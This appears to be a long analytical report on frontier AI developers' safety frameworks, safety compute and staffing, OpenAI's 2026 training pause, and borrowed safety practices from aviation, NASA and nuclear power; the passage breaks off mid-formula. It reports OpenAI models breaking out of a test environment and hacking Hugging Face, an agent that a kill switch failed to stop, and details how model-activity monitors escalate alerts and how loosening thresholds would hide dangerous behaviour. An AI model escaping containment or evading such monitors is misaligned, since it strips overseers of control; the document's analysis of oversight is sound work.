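OpenAI and Google DeepMind defined their danger levels in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had safety frameworks by December 2025. Nine addressed how often to test, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those that did all three.

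OpenAI used two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". It would not release a model with High capability in an area such as cybersecurity until it had sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model with Critical capability needed safeguards even during development. Reaching High can therefore serve as a warning that Critical may be next, although the definitions do not quantify the gap between them. Google DeepMind set "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Its levels cover deliberate misuse, automated AI research, and models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

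Such definitions describe the harm more directly than a multiple of compute does. They also leave more to the judgement of the company, which must decide whether a model has reached a level and whether the precautions are enough.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

In the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to make them safe, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It left the promise about finances out of the second version, in October 2024, and dropped the promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

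Anthropic now commits to delay development or release in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can already make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

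These commitments may rarely apply, because no company has a clear lead in a close race and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation exists. If three developers are each willing to delay but wait for strong evidence about the other two, all three may proceed without delay.

City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. This overstates the policy, which removes an obligation to pause but still allows a pause. In April, Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate.

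Anthropic's main argument was that the risk to the public depends on all developers together. It said that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) repeats the argument. Anthropic also cited the ambiguity of its tests, slow progress on government regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the highest security standards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that this was a U-turn and said stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

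Futurism's writer called the argument a spurious justification, because Anthropic could still lead by example and the political climate could change. The article also noted that the Pentagon, with which Anthropic had a $200 million contract, was threatening at the time to cut the company off over its limits on military use of Claude. But that dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not when to pause training, and the timing alone does not show that one led to the other.

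Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance organisation GovAI, took a more favourable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* after an initially negative reaction. They worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Since October 2024, a footnote in the policy had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. They preferred an honest statement of this position to a promise Anthropic would not keep, and noted that it had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

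Williams and Freund also described how the old policy could discourage a company from declaring that a model had reached a danger level, since the company might then have to take very expensive precautions or even pause. Ambiguous test results make it easier to avoid such a declaration. The new reports are meant to let Anthropic admit that a risk is high even when it decides to continue. However, the company still largely assesses itself, and outside review is compulsory only when a report both covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

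Anthropic's argument depends on how much its presence makes other developers safer. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If one pauses and the others do not change, the total risk drops from about 4.9% to 3.9%. The pause would increase the total risk only if it raised each of the other four developers' risk above about 1.25%. That could happen if they relied heavily on the paused company's safety research, or if its customers moved to a more careless rival. A pause could also lower the others' risk, for example by persuading a government to act. Anthropic knows more than outsiders about its influence on competitors, but it also makes money by continuing to develop AI, so its estimate needs independent support.

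## Compute and staff set aside for safety at AI developers

AI developers can be short of compute even when they have plenty of money. They order chips and data centres well in advance, so the compute available in any week is nearly fixed. Whatever they use for safety research, evaluations or monitoring can't be used to train the next model or serve paying customers.

### Why compute is hard to hold back

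The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) describes how OpenAI allocates computing power to its researchers, who have to apply to top executives for "credits", as researchers at other large technology firms do. People close to the company said that over several months, researchers who did not work on language models often got no credits, or too few to test their ideas properly. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's compute and investment. He did not say how much of that research, if any, was on safety.

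In April 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would not have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems (Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). In June he suggested that if rival developers' models keep improving at a similar pace, the developer with the most compute will win (Big Technology, *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*). Safety teams need the same chips as the products Brockman was discussing.

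The cost of reserving compute for safety depends on how much the chips could earn from customers. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and gives 20% of them to safety work. If each chip could earn $2 an hour, the developer forgoes about $350 million a year. If demand rises and each chip could earn $5 an hour, reserving the same 20,000 chips costs $876 million a year. An AI developer may therefore be most tempted to cut its safety compute when business is booming, whereas an airline is most tempted to cut safety spending in a bad year.

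Compute also cannot be stored as fuel can, so a developer cannot save unused chip hours for an emergency. To investigate a model's strange behaviour at short notice, the developer must either keep some chips idle in advance or interrupt other work. Interrupting work is usually cheaper, but someone needs the authority to stop another team's training run.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. A Bloomberg Opinion column republished in Mint describes the promise more broadly, as 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

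Because OpenAI based its promise on the compute it had in 2023, it could keep the promise in full while the share going to alignment shrank. If its compute tripled every year, an amount equal to 20% of the 2023 total would be under 7% of the total a year later and little more than 2% after two years. The promise also set no amount for any particular year, so the company could fall behind without clearly breaking it.

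Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team, and both its leaders had left. Fortune reported that the team never received the compute OpenAI had promised. Leike said publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He was not neutral, having lost an argument about resources, but he was well placed to know what his team had asked for and received. Without published figures for the team's compute use, outsiders cannot tell how far OpenAI fell short of its promise.

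### A count of safety staff

Safety staff are only slightly easier to count than compute. The Bloomberg columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they employed on safety, and all four declined to say. She then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety across the four companies, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

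The three companies that replied all disputed the estimate. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the number whose main job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. None of the three gave another number, and xAI did not respond.

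The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai's search included temporary fellows and people paid for reporting software flaws, which could inflate the count. But it could not find staff whose public profiles do not mention safety. If it missed half of all safety staff, the share would be nearly 7%. The 11,000 employees also include salespeople and lawyers. If only 4,000 of them did technical work, the 373 safety staff it found would be about 9% of that group.

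Anthropic's reply has some merit. An airline's safety department is small too, because pilots and mechanics do most of the work that keeps its aircraft safe. A small group can also achieve a lot. According to the column, roughly a dozen people at DeepMind did most of the work on protein folding that won a Nobel Prize. But outsiders can check a mechanic's inspection against a written schedule, and they have nothing similar for an AI engineer who spends part of the week on safety.

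A single count of safety staff cannot show drift. If a developer had 100 safety staff among 1,000 employees and now has 200 among 4,000, the number has doubled but their share of the workforce has fallen from 10% to 5%. Whether that makes the company less safe depends on how much safety work each new model creates. A second count by the same method would at least show whether the share is rising or falling, and the companies could settle most of the dispute by publishing their own figures and defining who counts as safety staff.

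### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of that month. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in other teams took over subjects such as biological and cyber risk.

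An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, telling ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The outlet's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) adds that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that different people are now responsible for different risks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team.

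Engadget called the change a staff cut in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which was written before the denial. The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led preparedness for about five months, moved to studying the implications of AI that can improve itself.

OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its planned IPO, which could value it at up to $1 trillion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The company had already dissolved its superalignment team and another that worked on readiness for advanced AI. Its head of safety systems, ethics lead and chief futurist all left in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes these exits as part of a spate of departures from the safety and alignment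 teams. But the chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer left too, and Business Insider counted twelve executive departures that year. The safety departures are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI cared less about safety.

There is a reasonable case for spreading the work out, because specialists who sit with the engineers building a model may notice problems sooner, and warnings filed with a central team can end up ignored. But it also makes staff harder to move between risks. Suppose twelve assessors are divided equally among three risks, and a new model needs eight people on cyber risk for a month. The head of a central team can move four across. In a divided structure, the person responsible for cyber risk has to borrow them from colleagues with their own deadlines. This matters less if the specialists cannot do one another's jobs, as a biologist may be little help with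 computer intrusions.

Safety staff's authority probably matters more than their place in the organisation. The project team responsible for the Nimrod's safety case also had to deliver savings, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had abolished the post of the chief engineer who might have objected. OpenAI's specialists report to a head of safety, Jain. The reorganisation may have done little harm to safety if she can delay a release over the objections of the people selling the product. If she can only advise, a separate team would not have helped much either.

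### OpenAI slows down

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding desired results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

The company's two main reasons were the Hugging Face breach and preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. It said the measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many tests and training jobs involving Astra stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Staff gave priority to safety and alignment work.

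A two-week pause is a modest delay. If the length of the longest task that models can do doubles every four months, a developer that stops completely for two weeks falls about 8% behind a rival on this measure. OpenAI continued other research during its pause.

Monitoring is the larger continuing cost. OpenAI previously monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or every use of a model with tools such as a web browser. Under the new rules, it monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts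 is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it covers, and says this figure varies a lot between jobs. A team with a fixed 120 units of compute can do 100 units of monitored work and must spend the other 20 on monitoring, so it loses about 17% of its output. Monitoring takes a much smaller share of the whole company's compute. If inference takes half of OpenAI's compute and 30% of that inference is monitored, monitoring takes about 3% of the total.

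The company says it will not charge customers for this, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That leaves OpenAI with a direct reason to make monitoring cheaper. A simple formula shows how it could do so:

Overhead = c + f × k

Here c is the cost of the detectors as a share of the cost of the compute they monitor, f is the share of activity they pass on for investigation, and k is the cost of investigating a piece of activity relative to the cost of producing it. With invented values of 2% for c, 3% for f and 6 for k, the overhead is 20%. If managers raise the threshold for suspicion so that the detectors pass on half as much, the overhead drops to 11%.

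That saving would appear in the next week's accounts, but any dangerous behaviour the detectors no longer passed on would go unnoticed unless it led to an incident. The change might still be sensible, because with fewer false alarms staff could take each alarm more seriously. OpenAI could check by investigating a random sample of the activity its detectors had cleared. Sampling a thousandth of that activity would add 0.6% to the cost in this example, though such a small sample could easily miss a rare problem.

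Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it was giving more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi. The summary of Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also mentions a shift of resources towards safety. Altman's quoted remark gives no figure, and "a lot" could mean a doubling of a very small share.

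If a developer published the share of its compute set aside for safety, it would also need to define what counts as safety work. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against the dangers posed by other AI (Pachocki, 2026). In the same passage, quoted in Willison (2026), he warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. If a developer counted training a defensive model as safety work, its safety share could rise sharply without any more compute going to finding faults in its models.

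All of the information about these measures comes from OpenAI, and the company could reverse most of them without asking anyone.

| Measure | Public evidence | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | OpenAI's account | Already over |
| Hold on the largest run | OpenAI's account | OpenAI decides that it has enough evidence of alignment |
| Monitoring | OpenAI's estimate of the cost | OpenAI monitors fewer jobs or investigates fewer alerts |
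| More compute for alignment | Altman's remark, without a figure | Executives give the credits to another team |
| Stronger isolation of risky work | OpenAI's description | Managers grant exemptions, though rebuilding the old systems would take effort |

Stronger isolation looks the most durable, because engineers have changed the equipment and undoing the changes would cost money. The compute shift is the least durable, since OpenAI can redirect chips in an afternoon.

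Not all the other developers followed. In August Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, Constantin reported. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips for this work, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and said that labs whose experiments had become unsafe should be shut down. Nvidia earns more when developers train more, and a developer that has fallen behind would benefit if everyone paused. These interests don't show that either argument is wrong, but they are a reason to look for independent evidence.

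### Are AI developers drifting as NASA and Boeing did?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers are predisposed to accept departures from safety norms. Drawing on Diane Vaughan's account of how people come to accept such departures, they identify four conditions that encourage this. Commercial pressure makes caution look like an obstacle, and past success makes people overconfident. In divided organisations, bad news doesn't reach the people who could act on it, and outside overseers lose their independence. They find all four conditions in AI development, whereas they think each of their historical cases mainly illustrates one or two.

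Their example of weak oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing chose to put larger engines on an existing design because that was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It also let airlines avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development it gave this software more power and made it rely on a single sensor. A faulty reading could make the software push the nose down repeatedly, and in both crashes the pilots could not overcome it.

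A separate assessment found each change acceptable, and Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the FAA. FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who had raised concerns. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also describes Boeing as a case of misplaced confidence in past success. The company argued that similar software had worked well in a military tanker, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways.

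AI developers resemble Boeing most closely in how they set and apply their standards. They write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. In some respects they have more freedom than Boeing had, because the FAA could legally refuse to certify its aircraft. Barkett and colleagues also argue that the expertise needed to judge advanced models develops mainly inside the companies, so outsiders fall further behind each year. That is plausible, but government bodies such as AISI have published useful results. Outside testers complain mostly about having too little time and access, which developers could provide.

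Competition is also strong. After Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model in independent tests, Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT. Suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute and use 20 for safety. If one cuts its safety compute to 10, it has 90 units for everything else, 12.5% more than its rival's 80. If the rival makes the same cut, neither has an advantage and both use half as much compute for safety as before.

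David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, resigned and criticised the company in The Atlantic. He said OpenAI fixes safety problems only when they emerge, and that AI developers work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries. According to Tom's Hardware, he cited the Hugging Face breach and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent. He also blamed a reliance on "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a model and learns from what goes wrong.

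Robinson spent more than three years at OpenAI, so his account of how staff responded to problems deserves weight. His comparison with other industries is weaker, because Davis-Besse's owner ignored boric acid for years and Alaska Airlines lengthened its maintenance intervals without recorded evidence that this was safe. But those industries had written intervals and independent investigators, which is why their staff's actions are known. Iterative deployment can reveal faults that no test would find. Like the trial and error that Wildavsky valued, however, it works only if the failures are survivable, and Robinson's main concern is irreversible harm.

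Kroll and colleagues agree that AI developers are neglecting lessons from older industries, such as the dangers of constantly rushing and of following safety procedures only for show. But they reject focusing on the hypothetical future AI that worries Robinson, because they think this draws attention away from how existing systems cause harm. They also argue that safety depends on how people, organisations and machines interact, so improving one component may do little. By that standard, OpenAI's new monitoring is useful only if staff have the time and authority to act on its alerts.

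### Evidence against the comparison

OpenAI's slowdown is the most obvious evidence against drift. The company stopped some of its most valuable work after a serious warning, whereas NASA kept launching shuttles despite seal damage before Challenger. OpenAI also told Axios that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. In September Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine the company's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

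A reversal after an incident is weak evidence by itself that an organisation still takes warnings seriously, because Rasmussen expected the effect of safety campaigns to wear off. OpenAI's decision about Astra is better evidence, because a test result led the company to extend monitoring to every use of the model with tools before Astra had caused any known harm. An organisation that had stopped taking warnings seriously would have been more likely to explain the result away.

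A shortage of cash does not seem to be making OpenAI or Anthropic cut safety. OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, and Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $47 billion by May, according to people cited by ETV Bharat, though these figures don't show whether either company is profitable. The research on airlines found the clearest effects on safety at small firms after bad years, and these companies look more like the large airlines that could borrow. OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier in 2026.

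However, Boeing was also large and profitable when it chose to modify the 737 to keep up with Airbus. If AI developers are drifting, the cause is probably similar rivalry, which more revenue would not remove while their rivals are growing just as fast. The statistics also suggest that risk can rise when a small saving decides whether a firm meets its target. Public shareholders would give OpenAI more such targets.

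A harder problem for Barkett and colleagues is that nobody has measured where the safe limit lies. NASA's engineers knew that the design allowed no erosion of the seals, so they could recognise any erosion as a departure from it. AI developers have few such standards. A cut in testing time or safety staff may bring a company closer to disaster, or it may remove work that was not helping. OpenAI clearly fell short of its 20% pledge, but that figure was never an estimate of how much alignment research would be enough.

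The accident record cannot fill that gap. AI has no equivalent of the nearly 1,000 airline accidents that Rose used to detect a modest effect of profits. The lack of a catastrophe is not very reassuring. Even if all its models were equally dangerous, a developer that had released 20 without a catastrophe could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 14% per release. Newer models are more capable, so the older releases are even weaker evidence of the next one's risk.

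Barkett and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They call their argument preliminary and accept that AI researchers discuss the risks of their own work more openly than NASA or Boeing did. They also write that "consistency is not proof". Departing researchers and revised policies could be signs of drift, or of companies learning from experience.

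They claim too much in citing the review by Sedlar and colleagues as consistent evidence that these processes occur in every industry examined, and in suggesting that the processes are part of how organisations manage risk under competition. The papers in that review were mostly conceptual, so they cannot show how common drift is.

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test of whether companies are learning or drifting. Changes to a company's safety rules should follow new information about safety if it is learning, and competitive events if it is drifting. The test can also cover changes to teams and compute, and the best-known cases since 2023 give mixed results.

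| Change | Effect on safety work | Apparent trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dissolves its superalignment team, 2024 | Reduction | Departures and a dispute over priorities |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Weaker commitment | Competition, along with ambiguous tests |
| OpenAI reorganises preparedness, July 2026 | Disputed | Streamlining before a flotation |
| OpenAI expands monitoring, August 2026 | Increase | The breach and Astra's test results |

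The reductions seem to have followed commercial pressure more often than evidence that the work was unnecessary, while the one clear increase followed new information about danger. This fits Rasmussen's account, in which pressure moves organisations towards the limit and they are occasionally pushed back from it. However, four well-publicised cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and a less critical observer could classify some of them differently. Anthropic, for example, gave a safety-related reason for its change, and OpenAI may have reorganised preparedness because it expected specialists to work better elsewhere.

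AI developers therefore resemble NASA and Boeing more clearly in the pressures they face than in the results of those pressures. They face intense rivalry and largely judge their own work, and OpenAI failed to protect at least one large commitment to safety research. Its later slowdown shows that managers can still respond to a warning. A better test will be whether the monitoring continues after a year without a serious incident, when the Hugging Face breach is no longer in the news and the monitoring still takes compute from paying customers.

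## Ways to stop margins being spent

A manager under pressure can nearly always find a reason why a particular margin is larger than necessary, and the reason may be sound. Most ways of protecting margins therefore limit what that manager can decide alone.

### Legal floors

A fixed minimum replaces judgement with a question of fact. Colleagues can argue for days about whether one more test is worth its cost, but a pilot can check on a gauge whether the aircraft still has 30 minutes of fuel. A legal minimum also applies to rivals, so a careful airline does not lose customers to one that would otherwise have carried less fuel. Airliners almost always land with their final reserve intact, which suggests that a clear minimum works most of the time.

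The European Union has a less strict minimum for AI testing. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers who sign it must give the teams that evaluate their most advanced models.

| Resource | Wording in Appendix 3.4 | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time "to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse the model evaluations" | "at least 20 business days", as an example that suits most risks and methods |
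| Compute | "adequate compute budgets, including to allow for sufficiently long model evaluation runs", and for parallel runs and repeats | None |
| Staff | "adequate staffing", in teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk | None |
| Engineering | "adequate engineering budgets and support" | None |

Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent outside evaluators, whom the developer must normally bring in. The developer can go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

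Twenty business days is far more than the few days some outside testers said they were getting in July 2026, but it will cover fewer rounds of testing as models take on longer tasks. The amount of compute that counts as "adequate" can grow with the tasks, but an inspector would find it much harder to prove that a developer had provided too little.

The exemption for similar models has a useful safeguard against drift. The older model must either predate the code or have gone through the full assessment, so a developer apparently cannot compare each new model only with its slightly weaker predecessor and let the differences add up. The developer must also allow "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for errors in the comparison.

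Developers don't have to sign the code, and can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026, including by recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It is too early to say whether the 20 days will hold.

Floors can fail by becoming targets, as the legal minimum for fuel did at some airlines. A weak national floor can also become a ceiling if it stops local governments from going further. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that a US federal law could require little more than disclosure while blocking stricter state laws. They named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the industry leaders setting the terms of that debate. In November 2026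 Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Separate budgets and technical authority

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. Foam from the fuel tank had punched a hole in the left wing during launch, and hot gas entered through it on re-entry. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003) reported that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board also blamed budgets, schedule pressure and complacent managers. According to the aviation journalist Warwick, the shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% in the 1990s.

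NASA had also promised to launch a major section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and gave managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. If managers had treated foam strikes as a serious fault, they would have had to delay the flights leading up to that launch. Engineers asked for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests.

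Foam had been coming off the tank since the first shuttle flight in 1981, so the cuts cannot explain why it did. They are more relevant to why nobody stopped the launches. The shuttle programme set its own technical requirements, granted waivers from them and paid for much of the safety work. A safety engineer who wanted to delay a flight therefore had to persuade the people who funded the work and were responsible for the schedule.

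The board proposed an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant waivers, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly, according to the text published by Spaceflight Now. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member. Warwick reported that the board did not trust vigilance alone to keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, much as Rasmussen would have expected.

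NASA placed the new authority in its chief engineer's office. According to SpaceRef, a task group that reviewed the changes concluded that NASA had met the intent of the board's recommendations because the programme's budget and schedule did not constrain the authority. NASA later passed much of the authority to engineers at its field centres.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. The shuttle flew safely in July. Because the two officials were independent, their disagreement reached the one person responsible for both safety and schedule, who accepted the risk openly. But they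 could only advise, while the board had wanted an authority that could refuse a waiver.

The shuttle flew 22 times after *Columbia* without losing a crew, which is compatible with a risk of up to about 13% per flight. The US Navy's submarines have a longer record. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme in which engineers independent of the project managers certify the parts that keep water out. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat in the previous half-century, and has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified one since. Submarine design and training also improved, so this record is not due to SUBSAFE alone. The programme has lasted for 60 years, even though the same Navy let training lapse on its destroyers in Japan.

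Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Thezvi writes that in practice the companies give them less, partly to protect trade secrets. Even with full access, an evaluator who can report a danger but cannot delay a release has no more power than the two NASA officials had in 2006.

### Alarms on the margin itself

Nuclear operators watch some of their margins continuously. Many US plants use software called a risk monitor, which recalculates the chance of damage to the reactor core whenever staff take equipment out of service. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC sets thresholds for how much a job adds to that risk. Below 1 in a million, normal controls are enough. Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, managers have to take further precautions, such as keeping other work away from the remaining pump when one is out of service. They should not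 normally choose to exceed 1 in 100,000.

Suppose the chance of core damage is normally 2 in 100,000 a year, and rises to 2 in 10,000 a year while one pump is out. Then

Added risk = (0.0002 − 0.00002) × days out ÷ 365

A three-day repair adds about 1.5 in a million to the risk, so it needs extra precautions. The repair would reach the upper threshold after about 20 days. The software estimates how much margin an extension would use, so a manager can compare that with the money it would save.

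Small jobs can still add up without setting off this alarm. If a plant does 50 jobs a year and each adds 0.9 in a million, none reaches the first threshold, but together they more than triple the yearly risk. The operator therefore needs a second alarm on the running total. The calculation also covers only the faults engineers have included. No risk monitor would have warned operators at Davis-Besse about the hole in the reactor lid, because nobody knew it was there.

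AI developers cannot calculate a probability of catastrophe in this way, but they can set alarms on the resources that protect against one. For example, if the minimum testing time is 20 working days, they could set an alarm at 25. If testing time then fell from 30 days to 24, the alarm would go off before anyone broke the rule. If the testing budget stayed the same but paid for fewer attempts at the longest tasks, an alarm on the number of attempts would reveal this, but an alarm on spending would not.

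Organisations also need to agree in advance how they will respond to an alarm. NASA had years of written evidence about its damaged seals, but managers could respond to each report by issuing another waiver.

### Cutting output to restore a margin

When capacity drops, the quickest way to restore the margin is often to reduce the load. The FAA did this in November 2025, during a US government shutdown in which air traffic controllers had to work without pay. More controllers were missing work, and officials said that pilots were reporting signs of fatigue in those who came in. The FAA ordered airlines to cut domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4% from 7 November, 6% from 11 November and 10% from 14 November.

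A modest cut in traffic can help, probably because it greatly shortens the time that tasks wait for a controller. If controllers are busy 95% of the time, a simple queueing formula gives an average wait of 19 times the length of a task. With 10% less traffic, they are busy 85.5% of the time, and the average wait drops to about six times the length of a task. Real controllers work on several tasks at once, but the wait should still fall by a much larger proportion than the traffic.

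The shutdown ended on 12 November. The FAA held the cut in flights at 6%, lowered it to 3% on the 15th and lifted it on the 17th. It said reports of short-staffed facilities had fallen from 81 on 8 November to one on the 16th. The cut probably explains little of that fall, because the promise of pay, not the cut, brought people back to work. Staffing reports also do not measure how close aircraft came to each other.

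Critics in Congress suspected that the administration was using the cuts to pressure its opponents, and asked for the safety data behind them. The FAA had not published the data, so outsiders could not judge whether 10% was too much or too little. The same percentage also applied to all 40 airports, although some had enough controllers. By the last full day, airlines were cancelling far fewer flights than the order required. A regulator that publishes its trigger for cuts in advance, such as a given number of vacant positions at one control centre, would be easier to trust and obey.

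The FAA could order every airline to cut at the same time, but an AI developer that slows down alone, as OpenAI did in August 2026, gives its rivals time to catch up. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. The Associated Press, in a story carried by WPXI, reported that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

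### Rules that bind every competitor

Amodei wants Congress to impose some of that delay on everyone. He proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and regulators who could block the training, internal use or release of a model with unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, with an exception for safety work.

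The wait is meant to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. If each generation needs the previous one's help, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, however fast the models work. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26. The rule would therefore have little effect while people still do much of the work, but would slow development considerably if automation took off.

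Developers could continue to use older models during the wait, so progress would not stop. They might also avoid the wait by improving a model in many small steps. If a 5% improvement did not count as significant, 15 in a row would double a model's capability without a wait. The law could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that had gone through a wait.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a different proposal on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better, for example with a successor to the systems that now read a model's written reasoning. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

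Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(p)

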